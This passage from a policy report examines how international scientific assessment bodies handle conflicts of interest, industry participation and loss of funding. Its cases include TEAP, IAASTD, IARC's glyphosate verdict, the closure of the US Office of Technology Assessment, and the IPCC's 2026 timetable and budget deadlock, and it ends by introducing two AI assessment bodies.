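These conditions were weaker for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries. Developed countries had to stop using it in 2005, except where a government could show that a use was critical and had no feasible alternative. A TEAP committee reviews requests for these exemptions. Some of its members had ties to growers or fumigant suppliers, or came from countries making requests. Claims about alternatives were also harder to check, since a treatment that works in one field may fail in another with different soil, weather and pests. The parties held a special meeting about the exemptions in 2004, and the United States received permission to use more than a third as much in 2005 as it had used in 1991. Some of the requests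 may have been justified, but outsiders had much more trouble telling which than they did with circuit boards.

The parties responded by tightening the rules but kept industry experts on the panel. TEAP now has a code of conduct, and its members file yearly declarations of interest, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes. The panel still issues progress reports, most recently the *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) in May.

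### The companies that walked out

Companies also helped to write the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), but several left before it was finished. Its sponsors wanted to know how farm research and technology could reduce hunger and poverty without ruining the environment. About 400 authors wrote a global report, five regional ones and a synthesis. Governments held half of the 60 seats on its bureau. The other half went to civil society, which here included companies as well as farmers' groups and campaigners.

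Genetically modified (GM) crops caused the most trouble. The five people who began the synthesis report's section on biotechnology included Deborah Keith of Syngenta, a seed and pesticide company, and Angelika Hilbeck, an ecologist at ETH Zurich. Hilbeck's account appears in *The row over the IAASTD report*, published by GMWatch, a website that campaigns against GM crops. According to another GMWatch article, Monsanto and Syngenta resigned in October 2007 without giving public reasons. Adam (2008) reported in the *Guardian* that BASF had also resigned, after a draft stressed the risks of GM crops and suggested they could cause problems for developing countries. CropLife International, the industry association, told *Nature* that companies had been unable to make headway in arguing for GM crops.

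*Nature* often defended biotechnology, but its editorial *Deserting the hungry?* (2008) said the companies were wrong to leave. It described as mainstream the view that biotechnology alone can't end hunger. An earlier report for Kofi Annan had not included expanding biotechnology among its seven main recommendations, even though one of its authors was perhaps Africa's strongest advocate of the technology.

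The companies still had a reasonable complaint. By 2007 farmers were growing GM crops on more than 100 million hectares, which is hard to reconcile with IAASTD's lukewarm conclusions about their benefits. Much of this land belonged to large farms in the Americas, while IAASTD was mainly concerned with the poor. That only partly answers the complaint, because millions of small farmers in China and India were also growing GM cotton by then.

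Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the results. The final text gave biotechnology a role but described it as contentious, with mixed evidence of benefits. Accounts differ on what the United States, Canada and Australia did. IPBES's *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*, a catalogue entry, records that they "did not fully approve" the global summary. Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report*, a page by supporters, states that they did not sign but welcomed the work as a valuable contribution. An account from the time on GMWatch describes a footnote recording reservations, after which the objectors accepted the report as a whole. The three countries therefore seem to have accepted the report without fully endorsing its summary.

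The IPBES entry calls the assessment's policy impact difficult to judge and lists no independent review of it. Global Agriculture maintains that the withdrawals did not affect the report's quality but made it harder for the report to win acceptance among some groups. Campaigners for small-scale farming still cite the findings, but many would have agreed with them anyway, so their support is weak evidence of the report's authority.

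IAASTD lacked most of the conditions that had helped TEAP. Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF competed for customers, but all of them sold or were developing GM crops, so none would gain from an unfavourable verdict. Rivalry between companies helps an assessment only if they would profit from different answers. The question was also much broader, and it is easier to settle whether a solvent works than whether a technology is good for poor farmers, which depends partly on what kind of farming one wants. Finally, no treaty had committed governments to a goal they would pursue with or without the companies, so the companies gave up little by leaving.

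### Glyphosate and the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), is stricter. Companies can send observers to its meetings, but experts with a serious conflict of interest can't help draft or decide its verdicts on what causes cancer.

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Monsanto had sold glyphosate under the name Roundup since 1974, and Bayer bought the company in 2018. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), European regulators and a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency reached more reassuring conclusions.

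Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a hazard and a risk. IARC's rules define a cancer hazard as something capable of causing cancer, and a risk as the probability that it will do so at a given level of exposure (IARC, 2019). IARC assesses hazards and groups them by the strength of the evidence, not by how many cancers they cause, so plutonium and processed meat are both in the top group. The joint panel assessed only the risk from traces of glyphosate in food.

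Suppose that 2% of people develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, during their lives. A 2019 analysis that combined several studies found a rate 41% higher among people with the most exposure to glyphosate products. If glyphosate caused the whole difference, heavy exposure would raise their lifetime risk from 2% to about 2.8%. That increase would matter a great deal to a farm worker who sprays every week, but it would be little help in estimating the risk to someone who eats bread with a trace of glyphosate.

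The experts also disagree about the evidence itself, as FactCheck.org explains in *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026). Several early studies asked people with lymphoma, or their relatives, to recall what they had sprayed. Most found some link, but illness can affect memory, and some of the studies did not account for other pesticides. The Agricultural Health Study asked American pesticide users about their exposure before following them for years. Its later analysis of more than 54,000 people found no association between glyphosate and lymphoma or cancer overall, though the heaviest users had a statistically uncertain increase in one type of leukaemia. In the animal studies, IARC cited rare kidney tumours in male mice, but the EPA dismissed them after a re-examination found another tumour in a mouse that had received no glyphosate.

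IARC considers only published or publicly available data so that outsiders can check its reasoning. This protects trust but leaves out some of the evidence. Regulators also read confidential studies that companies have to submit, which gives them more evidence but does less to protect trust. Companies can also influence the published literature. In December 2025 a journal retracted a review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, because an internal email suggested that Monsanto staff had ghostwritten it. Bayer denies that their contribution amounted to authorship.

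### The campaign against IARC

After the classification, thousands of people with lymphoma sued Monsanto. IARC (2018), a briefing by the agency's director, describes "unprecedented, coordinated efforts" to undermine the agency, largely by the agrochemical industry and associated media outlets. A Le Monde investigation found that Monsanto's law firm had written to all the non-American scientists on the glyphosate panel. Republicans on the US House science committee questioned IARC's work in letters and held a hearing in February 2018. This was more threatening than ordinary criticism because the United States was one of the agency's funders.

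One of the charges concerned Christopher Portier, an American statistician who attended the 2015 meeting and later worked as a consultant for law firms suing Monsanto. His critics alleged that he had steered the verdict while already working for the lawyers. IARC replied that it knew of no such contract at the time of the meeting. It had known about his part-time job with the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, and had therefore admitted him only as an "invited specialist", who could speak but could not assess the cancer evidence or join in the decision. In a formal reply to the committee, IARC (2018) added that it had no responsibility for what he did afterwards. Its current rules tell panel members to avoid paid work on a substance until the full volume is published, but Portier was not a panel member.

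Aaron Blair, who chaired the panel, also worked on the Agricultural Health Study and knew of unpublished results that showed no link with lymphoma. Domel, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, repeats the charge that these results would have changed IARC's analysis and that Blair did nothing to make them available. IARC answers that its rules exclude unpublished data, that the panel had considered an earlier null result from the same study, and that Blair testified he had not changed his mind. Blair seems to have followed the rules, but those rules kept the panel from considering newer evidence that he had seen.

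Reuters also compared a draft of the monograph with the final version and accused IARC of removing findings that glyphosate was harmless. According to IARC, most of those changes involved a review co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which the panel thought gave too little detail for anyone to check. IARC keeps its drafts secret to protect its experts from pressure, which is a serious reason given the letters they received. But the IPCC publishes its drafts, so outsiders can settle this kind of accusation themselves.

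The strongest evidence in IARC's favour came from Monsanto's observer, who had access to the drafts and discussions and said that the meeting had followed IARC's procedures. This shows that the process was proper, but not that the verdict was right. Tarone (2018), in *On the International Agency for Research on Cancer classification of glyphosate*, accepts IARC's criteria for the sake of argument and still concludes that its panel summarised the animal evidence badly. *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (2018) defends the agency and attributes the campaign against it to those with an economic interest in its verdicts.

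### Glyphosate in 2026

On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court sided with Monsanto by seven votes to two. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) explains that the case was about who decides what a pesticide label must say. The justices held that federal law overrides state-law claims that the company should have warned users. The ruling overturned a $1.25 million award to a man with blood cancer, DW reported, and Lieb (2026) expected it to block thousands of other lawsuits. The ruling did not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. A brief supporting the company, from the American Tort Reform Association (2026) and others, still blamed the litigation on a "flawed" IARC classification made eleven years earlier.

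In November, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three reviews. *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that one found an association between glyphosate products and blood cancers in people, and another found that glyphosate caused several kinds of tumour in laboratory animals. NIEHS, the institute responsible for the work, states in *Protocol Development* that the papers will not give formal verdicts on the strength of the evidence. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) objects that the reviews contain no new data and give little support for a link to cancer.

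The institute belongs to the health department, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., worked with lawyers suing Monsanto before he took office, but the administration he serves backed the company in the Supreme Court. Opponents of any federal finding can now point to someone with an interest in it, though neither fact shows that the scientists skewed their results. The EPA (2026) plans to finish a new risk assessment late this year and then invite public comment. On 5 December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described the experts as divided.

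IARC's verdict on glyphosate has been very influential. It helped start the lawsuits and led California to list the chemical as a carcinogen. But regulators did not accept the verdict without checking it, so it had little authority with them.

### Who gets to see a declaration of interests

Assessment bodies handle experts' declarations of interests differently. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare the approaches of the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, WHO and the IPCC. They favour the most open of the three for the UN AI Panel, which had published no declarations by individual members when its first report came out.

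| Body | Who sees the declarations | What can happen to an expert with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database of individual forms | The agency limits the expert's role according to the interest |
| WHO, as applied by IARC | The agency sees the form, and the public sees a summary about two months before the meeting | The expert may advise but may not judge the cancer evidence |
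| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The expert has to resolve the conflict or, with rare exceptions, step aside |
| TEAP | Anyone, in yearly published declarations | The expert may have to withdraw from a discussion |
| Chemicals panel | Not agreed | Not agreed |

Publishing experts' declarations of interests early lets outsiders report anything an expert left out. It also gives lobbyists more time to look for damaging material on the experts they want to discredit. The IPCC's method spares authors this, but readers have to trust a committee whose evidence they can't see.

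Bodies also have to decide what counts as an interest. WHO's form covers jobs, consulting, research money, paid testimony and public positions on the subject. Under the IPCC's 2011 policy, a strong opinion is not a conflict if the person has nothing to gain from it. The WHO approach could identify a campaigner with no financial stake, but it could also count against any scientist who has said publicly what her own research shows.

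Companies complain that such rules single them out. The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby group, objects that IARC treats experts who work outside universities and research institutes as inherently conflicted. IARC is right that an employee of Monsanto should not vote on glyphosate. But university scientists can have a stake too. The 2019 analysis's first author, for example, has testified for people suing over glyphosate, and a rule based only on employment would miss this.

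### The new chemicals panel

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in Uruguay in June 2025. It needs good conflict-of-interest rules more than most bodies, because companies have a stake in almost everything it will assess. They may also hold data that nobody else has. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), there is little or no safety data on most of the 350,000 chemicals in use.

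UNEP's secretariat drafted a policy for the panel in *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023), two years before the founding meeting, but that meeting only passed a draft on to the first plenary. IPEN (2025), a network of groups campaigning against toxic chemicals, wants the policy to cover everyone involved, including the panel's decision-making body, and wants every declaration published online with the panel's evaluation of it. Stockholm University recommends keeping experts with a conflict out of decisions and core work while still letting them contribute. Companies can hand over their data without helping to write the conclusions, although some people argue that industry must take part directly because it owns the data. Someone from a company may still have to explain how it produced the data, and a rule like IARC's for invited specialists would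 allow that.

The first plenary, held in Geneva in February 2026, did not reach the policy. Governments agreed on only 12 of 50 rules of procedure, adopted no agenda and set up no trust fund, though they elected a chair and most of the bureau. Russia refused to allow a vote on a contested bureau seat that its candidate might lose, and the rules had to come first. Two delegations also wanted to allow private meetings, possibly including those of expert bodies, which would make it harder for outsiders to see whether a member with a conflict of interest had stayed out of a discussion. One observer thought 2030 would be a very ambitious date for the first assessments.

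Ninety member governments sent representatives to an informal meeting in Bangkok in October to discuss the rules, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*. The panel still has no conflict-of-interest policy because the plenary has yet to resume.

### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

There seems to be no study of how disclosure affects an international assessment body, but experiments in other settings give reasons for caution. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more for high estimates suggested about $20, or about $24 when they also had to disclose this incentive. Disclosure may have made them feel free to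 exaggerate, or feel that they had to exaggerate more because the volunteers would discount their advice. The volunteers did discount it, but not enough, so their estimates were higher with disclosure than without it.

Those advisers had no way to avoid their conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could avoid a conflict, having to disclose it made more of them do so. Some assessment authors can avoid conflicts more easily than others. A professor can turn down a consulting contract if she knows it will be listed next to her name, but an engineer who works for a company in the industry can't easily leave her job.

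Disclosure can also reduce trust that a study deserves. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in trials that disclosed company funding, even when the trials were rigorous. But readers may also ignore disclosures. In a study published in 2019 by Leslie John and colleagues, a medical journal showed authors' conflict-of-interest declarations to some reviewers of about 1,500 manuscripts and withheld them from others. The declarations had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings.

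Declarations of interest are therefore probably most useful to the people who assign roles. A body can use them to stop a fumigant supplier from judging requests to use his own product, so readers don't have to guess how far to discount his opinion.

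## Survival and the loss of sponsors

Good rules on conflicts of interest help readers trust a body's findings, but they don't guarantee its funding. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), although members of both parties had used its reports for two decades. In December 2026 the IPCC was four weeks away from losing permission to spend its own money, even though dozens of governments wanted its next reports as soon as possible. By contrast, the Global Biodiversity Assessment had the money to finish its report, but governments made little use of it.

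### An office for both parties

In the late 1960s, members of Congress had to vote on supersonic airliners, missile defences and pollution controls. Most of their technical advice came from the president's departments or from lobbyists. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave Congress its own office for technical advice, which began work in 1974. Twelve legislators governed it, split equally between the chambers and between the parties, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate.

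OTA's early years went badly. Republicans complained that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chair, ran the office through his own appointees. Later directors took control of hiring, and John Gibbons, a physicist who led OTA from 1979 to 1993, built its reputation for even-handedness. By the early 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Over its lifetime, it published around 750 reports and papers.

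A study usually began when a committee chair asked for one, often jointly with its senior member from the other party. If the board agreed, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel from companies, universities and campaign groups, deliberately including people who would disagree. The panel criticised the work but did not write or approve it. Staff and contractors drafted the report, outside experts reviewed it, and the board voted on whether to release it. Legislators therefore controlled the questions and could hold up publication, but they did not edit the text.

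OTA reports normally set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one, but some still had clear consequences. In 1983 OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Supporters also credited OTA with saving the government $368 million by questioning a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration.

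OTA's work on missile defence made it enemies. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. The following year Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a paper for OTA on the lasers and particle beams it might use. He concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. Pentagon officials said the paper contained errors and wanted OTA to withdraw it, but OTA refused. In a longer study in 1988, OTA warned that the shield's software might fail catastrophically in its first real battle, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Conservative critics had other complaints. In his 1980 book *Fat City*, the journalist Donald Lambro included OTA among his examples of government waste.

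### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to shrink the government. Amo Houghton, a Republican who had run the glass company Corning, led an effort to save OTA, and in June 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version. The Senate voted against funding it, and the office closed that September.

Some people saw this as revenge for the missile-defence reports. Gibbons's departure to become President Clinton's science adviser can't have helped. But Republicans controlled the Senate when Carter's paper came out, and OTA kept its funding for eleven more years. Houghton's campaign also shows that the party was divided.

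Members also complained that OTA was slow. A full study took 18 months to two years, so a representative on a two-year term could request one and lose the seat before it appeared. The Congressional Research Service, another congressional support agency, could answer a question within days. The difference in speed may explain why the new leaders spared the Research Service, but not why they closed OTA in 1995, since OTA had been just as slow ten years earlier.

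The timing makes more sense if the cut was symbolic. Republican leaders wanted to reduce spending across the government and thought they should start with Congress. OTA accounted for about 1% of the legislative branch's budget and roughly 0.0015% of federal spending. Closing it saved almost nothing, but let them say they had abolished an entire agency.

OTA also had few defenders. Its main clients were committee chairs and their staff, and many of the chairs had just lost their positions. The 1992 and 1994 elections had brought in almost 200 new House members, most of whom had little experience with OTA.

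The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA became neutral to survive. A president's adviser has one boss and gains by being loyal, but OTA answered to many committees run by rival politicians, any of whom could turn against it. Avoiding recommendations kept all of them reasonably satisfied. The strategy worked for years, but it left OTA without a faction that would suffer much from its closure.

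Bimber's account helps explain why so few people were willing to fight for a respected office, but partisanship would not necessarily have been safer. Republicans thought the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, was too close to the Democrats, and they cut its budget by about a quarter. It survived because Congress still needed an auditor. The Congressional Budget Office, which the law requires to estimate the cost of bills, also survived. Nothing in the legislative process required an OTA report. Congress probably acted in 1995 because it wanted a symbolic cut, and it probably chose OTA because closing it would not interrupt legislative work.

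### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so the office still exists in law, without staff or a budget. Its reports remain online, and people still cite them. Parliaments in Britain, Germany and elsewhere had already set up similar offices, which kept operating after OTA lost its funding.

The congressional auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took over part of OTA's work. It published a trial technology assessment on biometric border checks in 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. This arrangement is harder to attack because the team belongs to an agency with thousands of staff, whose head serves a single 15-year term. It also gives legislators less say over the studies than they had through OTA's board.

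Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, tried repeatedly to restore OTA's funding. Mark Takano, another Democrat, continued the effort after him, but the House voted against it in 2016, 2017 and 2018. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. The National Academy of Public Administration, in a study Congress had ordered, then recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. Because these two agencies already served as substitutes, a new office looked like duplication, which had been one of the original complaints about OTA.

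### A timetable that governments could not agree

The IPCC survives, but its member governments have been unable to agree on when it should publish its seventh assessment, which began in July 2023. In each of the six earlier cycles, according to Carbon Brief, governments settled the dates of the main volumes within 7 to 23 months. *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026) notes that they also routinely followed the advice of the scientists in charge. This time they failed to agree at six sessions in a row, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa, and by December 2026 the cycle had run for 41 months without agreed dates.

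The dispute is about whether all three IPCC volumes should be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends in November 2028. Delegates meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
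| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The scientists leading the work proposed the first option, and the third came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. These two options differ by nine months for the volume on impacts and ten months for the volume on cutting emissions. The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and governments go through the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical-science volume would be out by then. Even on the fastest schedule, the other two would be ready only for the final political negotiations.

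### The case for 2028 and the case for waiting

Supporters of the earlier dates point out that governments promised in the Paris Agreement to use the best available science in each stocktake, and that in the first one they asked the IPCC to provide relevant and timely information for the second. The Netherlands said at Bangkok that later reports would be much less relevant to policy. Vanuatu had argued at Lima that a delay would deprive countries of information they needed before important meetings. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that favours strong climate action, reported that most countries, including the least developed countries and small island states, supported the 2028 timetable.

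They also deny that the schedule is rushed. Luxembourg said that the pandemic had delayed the sixth assessment, so the fifth was a fairer comparison. Saint Kitts and Nevis added that the seventh assessment has fewer special reports. At Lima the scientists in charge offered longer review periods, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) records that neither side changed its position.

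India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have been the most vocal opponents, and *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) adds China. The fullest statement of their case is in *IPCC's AR7 Timeline Impasse Persists* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to it. India wants governments to have enough time for each review and a gap before the next one. It also wants reviews not to coincide with UN climate meetings, which often occupy the same officials, and authors to have a guaranteed minimum time to address comments. Ministries with few climate specialists need longer to review reports. Kenya's IPCC focal point, Patricia Nying'uro, said that researchers in developing countries also need more time to do studies and publish them before the cut-off date.

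India also points to a mismatch in timing. Stocktakes come every five years, while recent IPCC cycles have taken about seven. India told the Bangkok session that even if the seventh assessment were ready in 2027, no main volume of the eighth could be finished for the third stocktake in 2033. The IPCC had considered this mismatch as early as 2017. A task group looked at five-year cycles, ten-year cycles with an update halfway, and seven-year cycles with special reports for each stocktake, but it could not agree on any.

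The argument about time to review drafts is stronger than the one about new research. Nine or ten extra months would let a small ministry read two long drafts one after the other, but few research teams could get funding, collect data and publish in that time. Hungary said later deadlines would not make the process more inclusive. The least developed countries' support for 2028 makes it hard to present the dispute as rich countries against poor ones, although many African governments sided with India and Kenya at Bangkok.

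Some opponents may mainly want the reports to miss the stocktake. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that they are largely the countries that have slowed negotiations on cutting emissions. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, saw clear obstruction but also "interesting and legitimate comments on inclusivity". She is probably right about both. Kenya and Saudi Arabia can back the same dates for different reasons, and a government that wants delay has reason to use an argument that others make sincerely.

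### The American exit

The IPCC also has less money. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives only the general reason that they are all "contrary to the interests of the United States". Under the order, agencies must stop taking part in these organisations and funding them. UNSCEAR and the ozone treaty are not on the list, but the review that produced the list was still under way.

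The retreat had already started in February 2025, when the administration kept its delegates away from the IPCC's Hangzhou session and NASA ended its contract for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions. A network of American universities with observer status then nominated authors in the government's place, so American scientists still write for the IPCC.

The United States had been the largest contributor to the IPCC's trust fund over its history, and Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) described the budget as under significant pressure after the withdrawal. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the IPCC's secretariat told governments at Bangkok that spending had already exceeded contributions in 2024 and 2025. If contributions stay at their present level, the money will run out by the end of 2028, about when the IPCC should be finishing its main volumes. The secretariat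 also presented plans for cuts, the most severe of which would move all meetings online. South Korea promised to double its contribution that year, and Sweden promised to raise its own by 150%.

### From Addis Ababa to the December budget

The disputes over money and dates merged because a budget has to pay for particular meetings in particular months. Until 2026 this hardly mattered, because every proposed timetable had authors doing much the same work in the early years, so governments could approve one year's budget at a time. At Lima in October 2025, after talks on the dates had failed again, IPCC chair Jim Skea proposed adopting the 2026 budget anyway, and governments agreed on the final evening.

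The schedules begin to diverge in 2027, so a budget that pays for an author meeting in a given month can favour one of them. At Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, one of the countries able to block a budget, warned that putting off the timetable until October might leave the IPCC without one. That happened at Addis Ababa, where Skea suspended the session on its last evening with neither the timetable nor the budget settled, and called it a "profound disappointment". In November, IPCC authors issued an open letter about the shortage of money and the uncertain dates, as Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

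If governments had not agreed on a 2027 budget by the end of December, the IPCC could not have spent even the money it had. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that the secretariat would have had no right to pay for its daily work, author meetings or panel sessions. The talks resumed online on 1 December, although more than 30 African governments had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

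Early on 4 December governments agreed on a partial budget of about 9.4 million Swiss francs for 2027, about a sixth less than the revised budget for 2026, according to El Folio's *El IPCC aprueba fondos para 2027 y deja su informe sin fecha* (2026). The workload, meanwhile, is growing. The budget covers the secretariat and some of the work on the reports, but several author meetings and preparations for the synthesis report still need approval. Governments postponed the decision on the timetable to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea called the result a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called this "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

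Drafting continued throughout the dispute. Authors from the three working groups held their first joint meeting in December 2025, and Skea said in spring 2026 that the dispute had not delayed the science. The authors have been following a schedule that would finish in 2028. But Skea had also said that publishing everything by then required a decision before the end of 2026, and governments have now missed that deadline. If governments also refuse to pay for author meetings in 2027, they could delay the reports without agreeing to a delay.

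This is still a loss of capacity more than of authority. Both camps treat the reports as important, and small island states would be unlikely to fight for dates if they planned to ignore the findings. But a long delay could also weaken the IPCC's authority somewhat. Bill Hare, head of Climate Analytics, fears that missing the stocktake would leave room for "so-called science" from elsewhere. De Pryck notes that governments could use respectable alternatives, such as UNEP's yearly reports on emissions or data from the International Energy Agency. If governments find those good enough in 2028, they may question whether they need to wait for the IPCC in 2033.

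### How IPBES has managed

The United States also left IPBES under the same order, but IPBES has had a calmer year. In February 2026, about a month after Trump signed the order, governments approved the platform's assessment of business and biodiversity despite arguing over human rights and indigenous peoples' consent.

IPBES depends on voluntary payments too. Norway paid much of the early cost, Germany hosts the secretariat in Bonn, and institutes in several countries provide staff for individual assessments. Its financial rules don't allow private contributions to exceed public ones, and they require a working reserve of about 10% of the annual budget, enough to cover a little over five weeks of spending.

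In 2017 the IPBES plenary postponed new assessments because contributions had fallen short. It started two of them a year later, on invasive species and on the use of wild species, and published both in the early 2020s. The United States was a founding member and regular donor, so its exit could cause similar delays. The business assessment was nearly complete when Trump signed the order, so its approval is little evidence of how IPBES will pay for the next ones.

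IPBES's calmer year suggests that the American withdrawal alone did not cause the IPCC's crisis. A body that is short of money has to do less, but its members can usually agree on what to drop. The IPCC's members disagreed about what the money should pay for.

### Do bodies die because they get the science wrong?

Accusations of bad science played little part in the push to close OTA, although scientists often assume that a serious mistake is the worst thing that can happen to an assessment body. By 1995 many of the people who wanted to close OTA were calling it slow or redundant. The Pentagon had accused it of errors in 1984, but its main conclusion about missile defense has held up well, since the United States still has no near-perfect shield against a large nuclear attack.

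The IPCC's history also counts against the idea that errors are the main threat to an assessment body's survival. The IPCC survived the 2010 scandal over its error about Himalayan glaciers and reformed its procedures. In 2026 it nearly ran out of permission to spend money, although no comparable error had come to light.

The best evidence on the other side is from 2011, when the US House of Representatives voted by 244 to 179 to stop funding the IPCC, a year after the glacier scandal and the stolen emails. Blaine Luetkemeyer, the Republican who proposed this, cited the scandals. The Senate did not agree, and the payments continued. The House vote split largely along party lines, so the scandals probably gave the IPCC's opponents a better argument without creating many new opponents.

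In these cases, accuracy did little to keep a sponsor that had other reasons to leave. Accuracy may still matter, since OTA, the IPCC and IPBES all did careful work and can't show what happens to a body that is often wrong. Such a body might lose its readers early and close without anyone writing its history.

### Which protections would have helped

OTA lost its only sponsor, while the IPCC lost a large funder and then could not get its remaining members to approve a budget. A safeguard against one of these threats may be useless against another.

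| Protection | OTA, 1995 | IPCC, after the US exit | IPCC, 2026 budget dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many funders | Might have kept it open, but no longer as Congress's own office | Helps, if others pay more | No help |
| Legal status | Had it, and closed anyway | Might have slowed the exit | Would help if it fixed the dates |
| Cash reserve | A few months at most | Lasts until about the end of 2028 | No help without permission to spend |
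| Majority voting | Congress closed it by majority vote | No help | Could have ended the deadlock |
| Automatic renewal of the budget | Congress could still have voted to end it | No help | Would have removed the deadline |

Having many funders is the best protection against losing one. When the first Trump administration stopped paying the IPCC in 2017, French President Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would cover the gap. But in an intergovernmental body each funder usually has a seat in the plenary, so adding funders adds members who can block a decision. The IPCC could take money from foundations, as IPBES does, but this might make some governments suspicious of the foundations' influence.

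At Bangkok the Netherlands suggested using the UN's scale of assessments as a guide to what each country should give. The scale bases each country's share largely on the size of its economy. Even making contributions compulsory doesn't guarantee payment. Compulsory contributions fund the UN's regular budget, which supports UNSCEAR, and the UN still has to freeze spending when large members pay late.

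Legal status protects an assessment body less than it seems to. OTA closed even though an act of Congress had established it, and Trump's withdrawal list includes the UN climate convention, which is a treaty. A country must at least give a year's notice to leave that convention, while the IPCC has no similar rule. A treaty would have helped more in the timetable dispute. The Montreal Protocol sets the interval between the ozone panel's reviews, so a country that dislikes the schedule has to persuade the others to change it. In the IPCC, a country can block a proposed schedule by withholding its agreement.

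Majority voting would take away that power. The IPCC's principles already allow votes on procedural matters, under the WMO's rules, when consensus fails. Saudi Arabia maintains that the timetable is a matter of substance, and at Bangkok it asked that procedural decisions require consensus too. The Netherlands objected. A vote might also have been closer than supporters of 2028 expect. When delegates at Bangkok considered setting up a task group on the timetable, Bomzan counted 23 countries in favour and 30 that preferred no decision. Neither side had two-thirds, though the question was about process and many members were absent.

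Winning a vote could also harm the IPCC, which needs China and India to nominate authors, review drafts and approve summaries. It would gain little from a timetable that they refused to follow. The Codex vote on beef hormones set the standard but did not persuade the European governments that lost.

A simpler rule would have prevented the December emergency. If members can't agree on a new budget, the secretariat could keep spending at the previous year's level until they do, as far as its cash allows. Several national governments already have a similar rule for their own budgets. The rule would not settle the timetable, and countries that use the budget as leverage would probably oppose it. A new body could adopt it at the start, before any member has a deadline to exploit.

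## The two international AI assessments and their first results

Neither AI assessment has a plenary, so governments can't block their budgets or reports the way a few have held up the IPCC's timetable. But both are vulnerable in other ways, because the International AI Safety Report relies on the British government for its secretariat and the UN AI Panel relies on voluntary donations. Both are also very new, and the panel first met only in March 2026.

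| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Sponsor | UK government | UN General Assembly |
| Selection of experts | Governments nominate an advisory panel, but not the writers | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
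| Government role | Nominees comment on drafts but approve nothing | Governments appoint the members but approve nothing they write |
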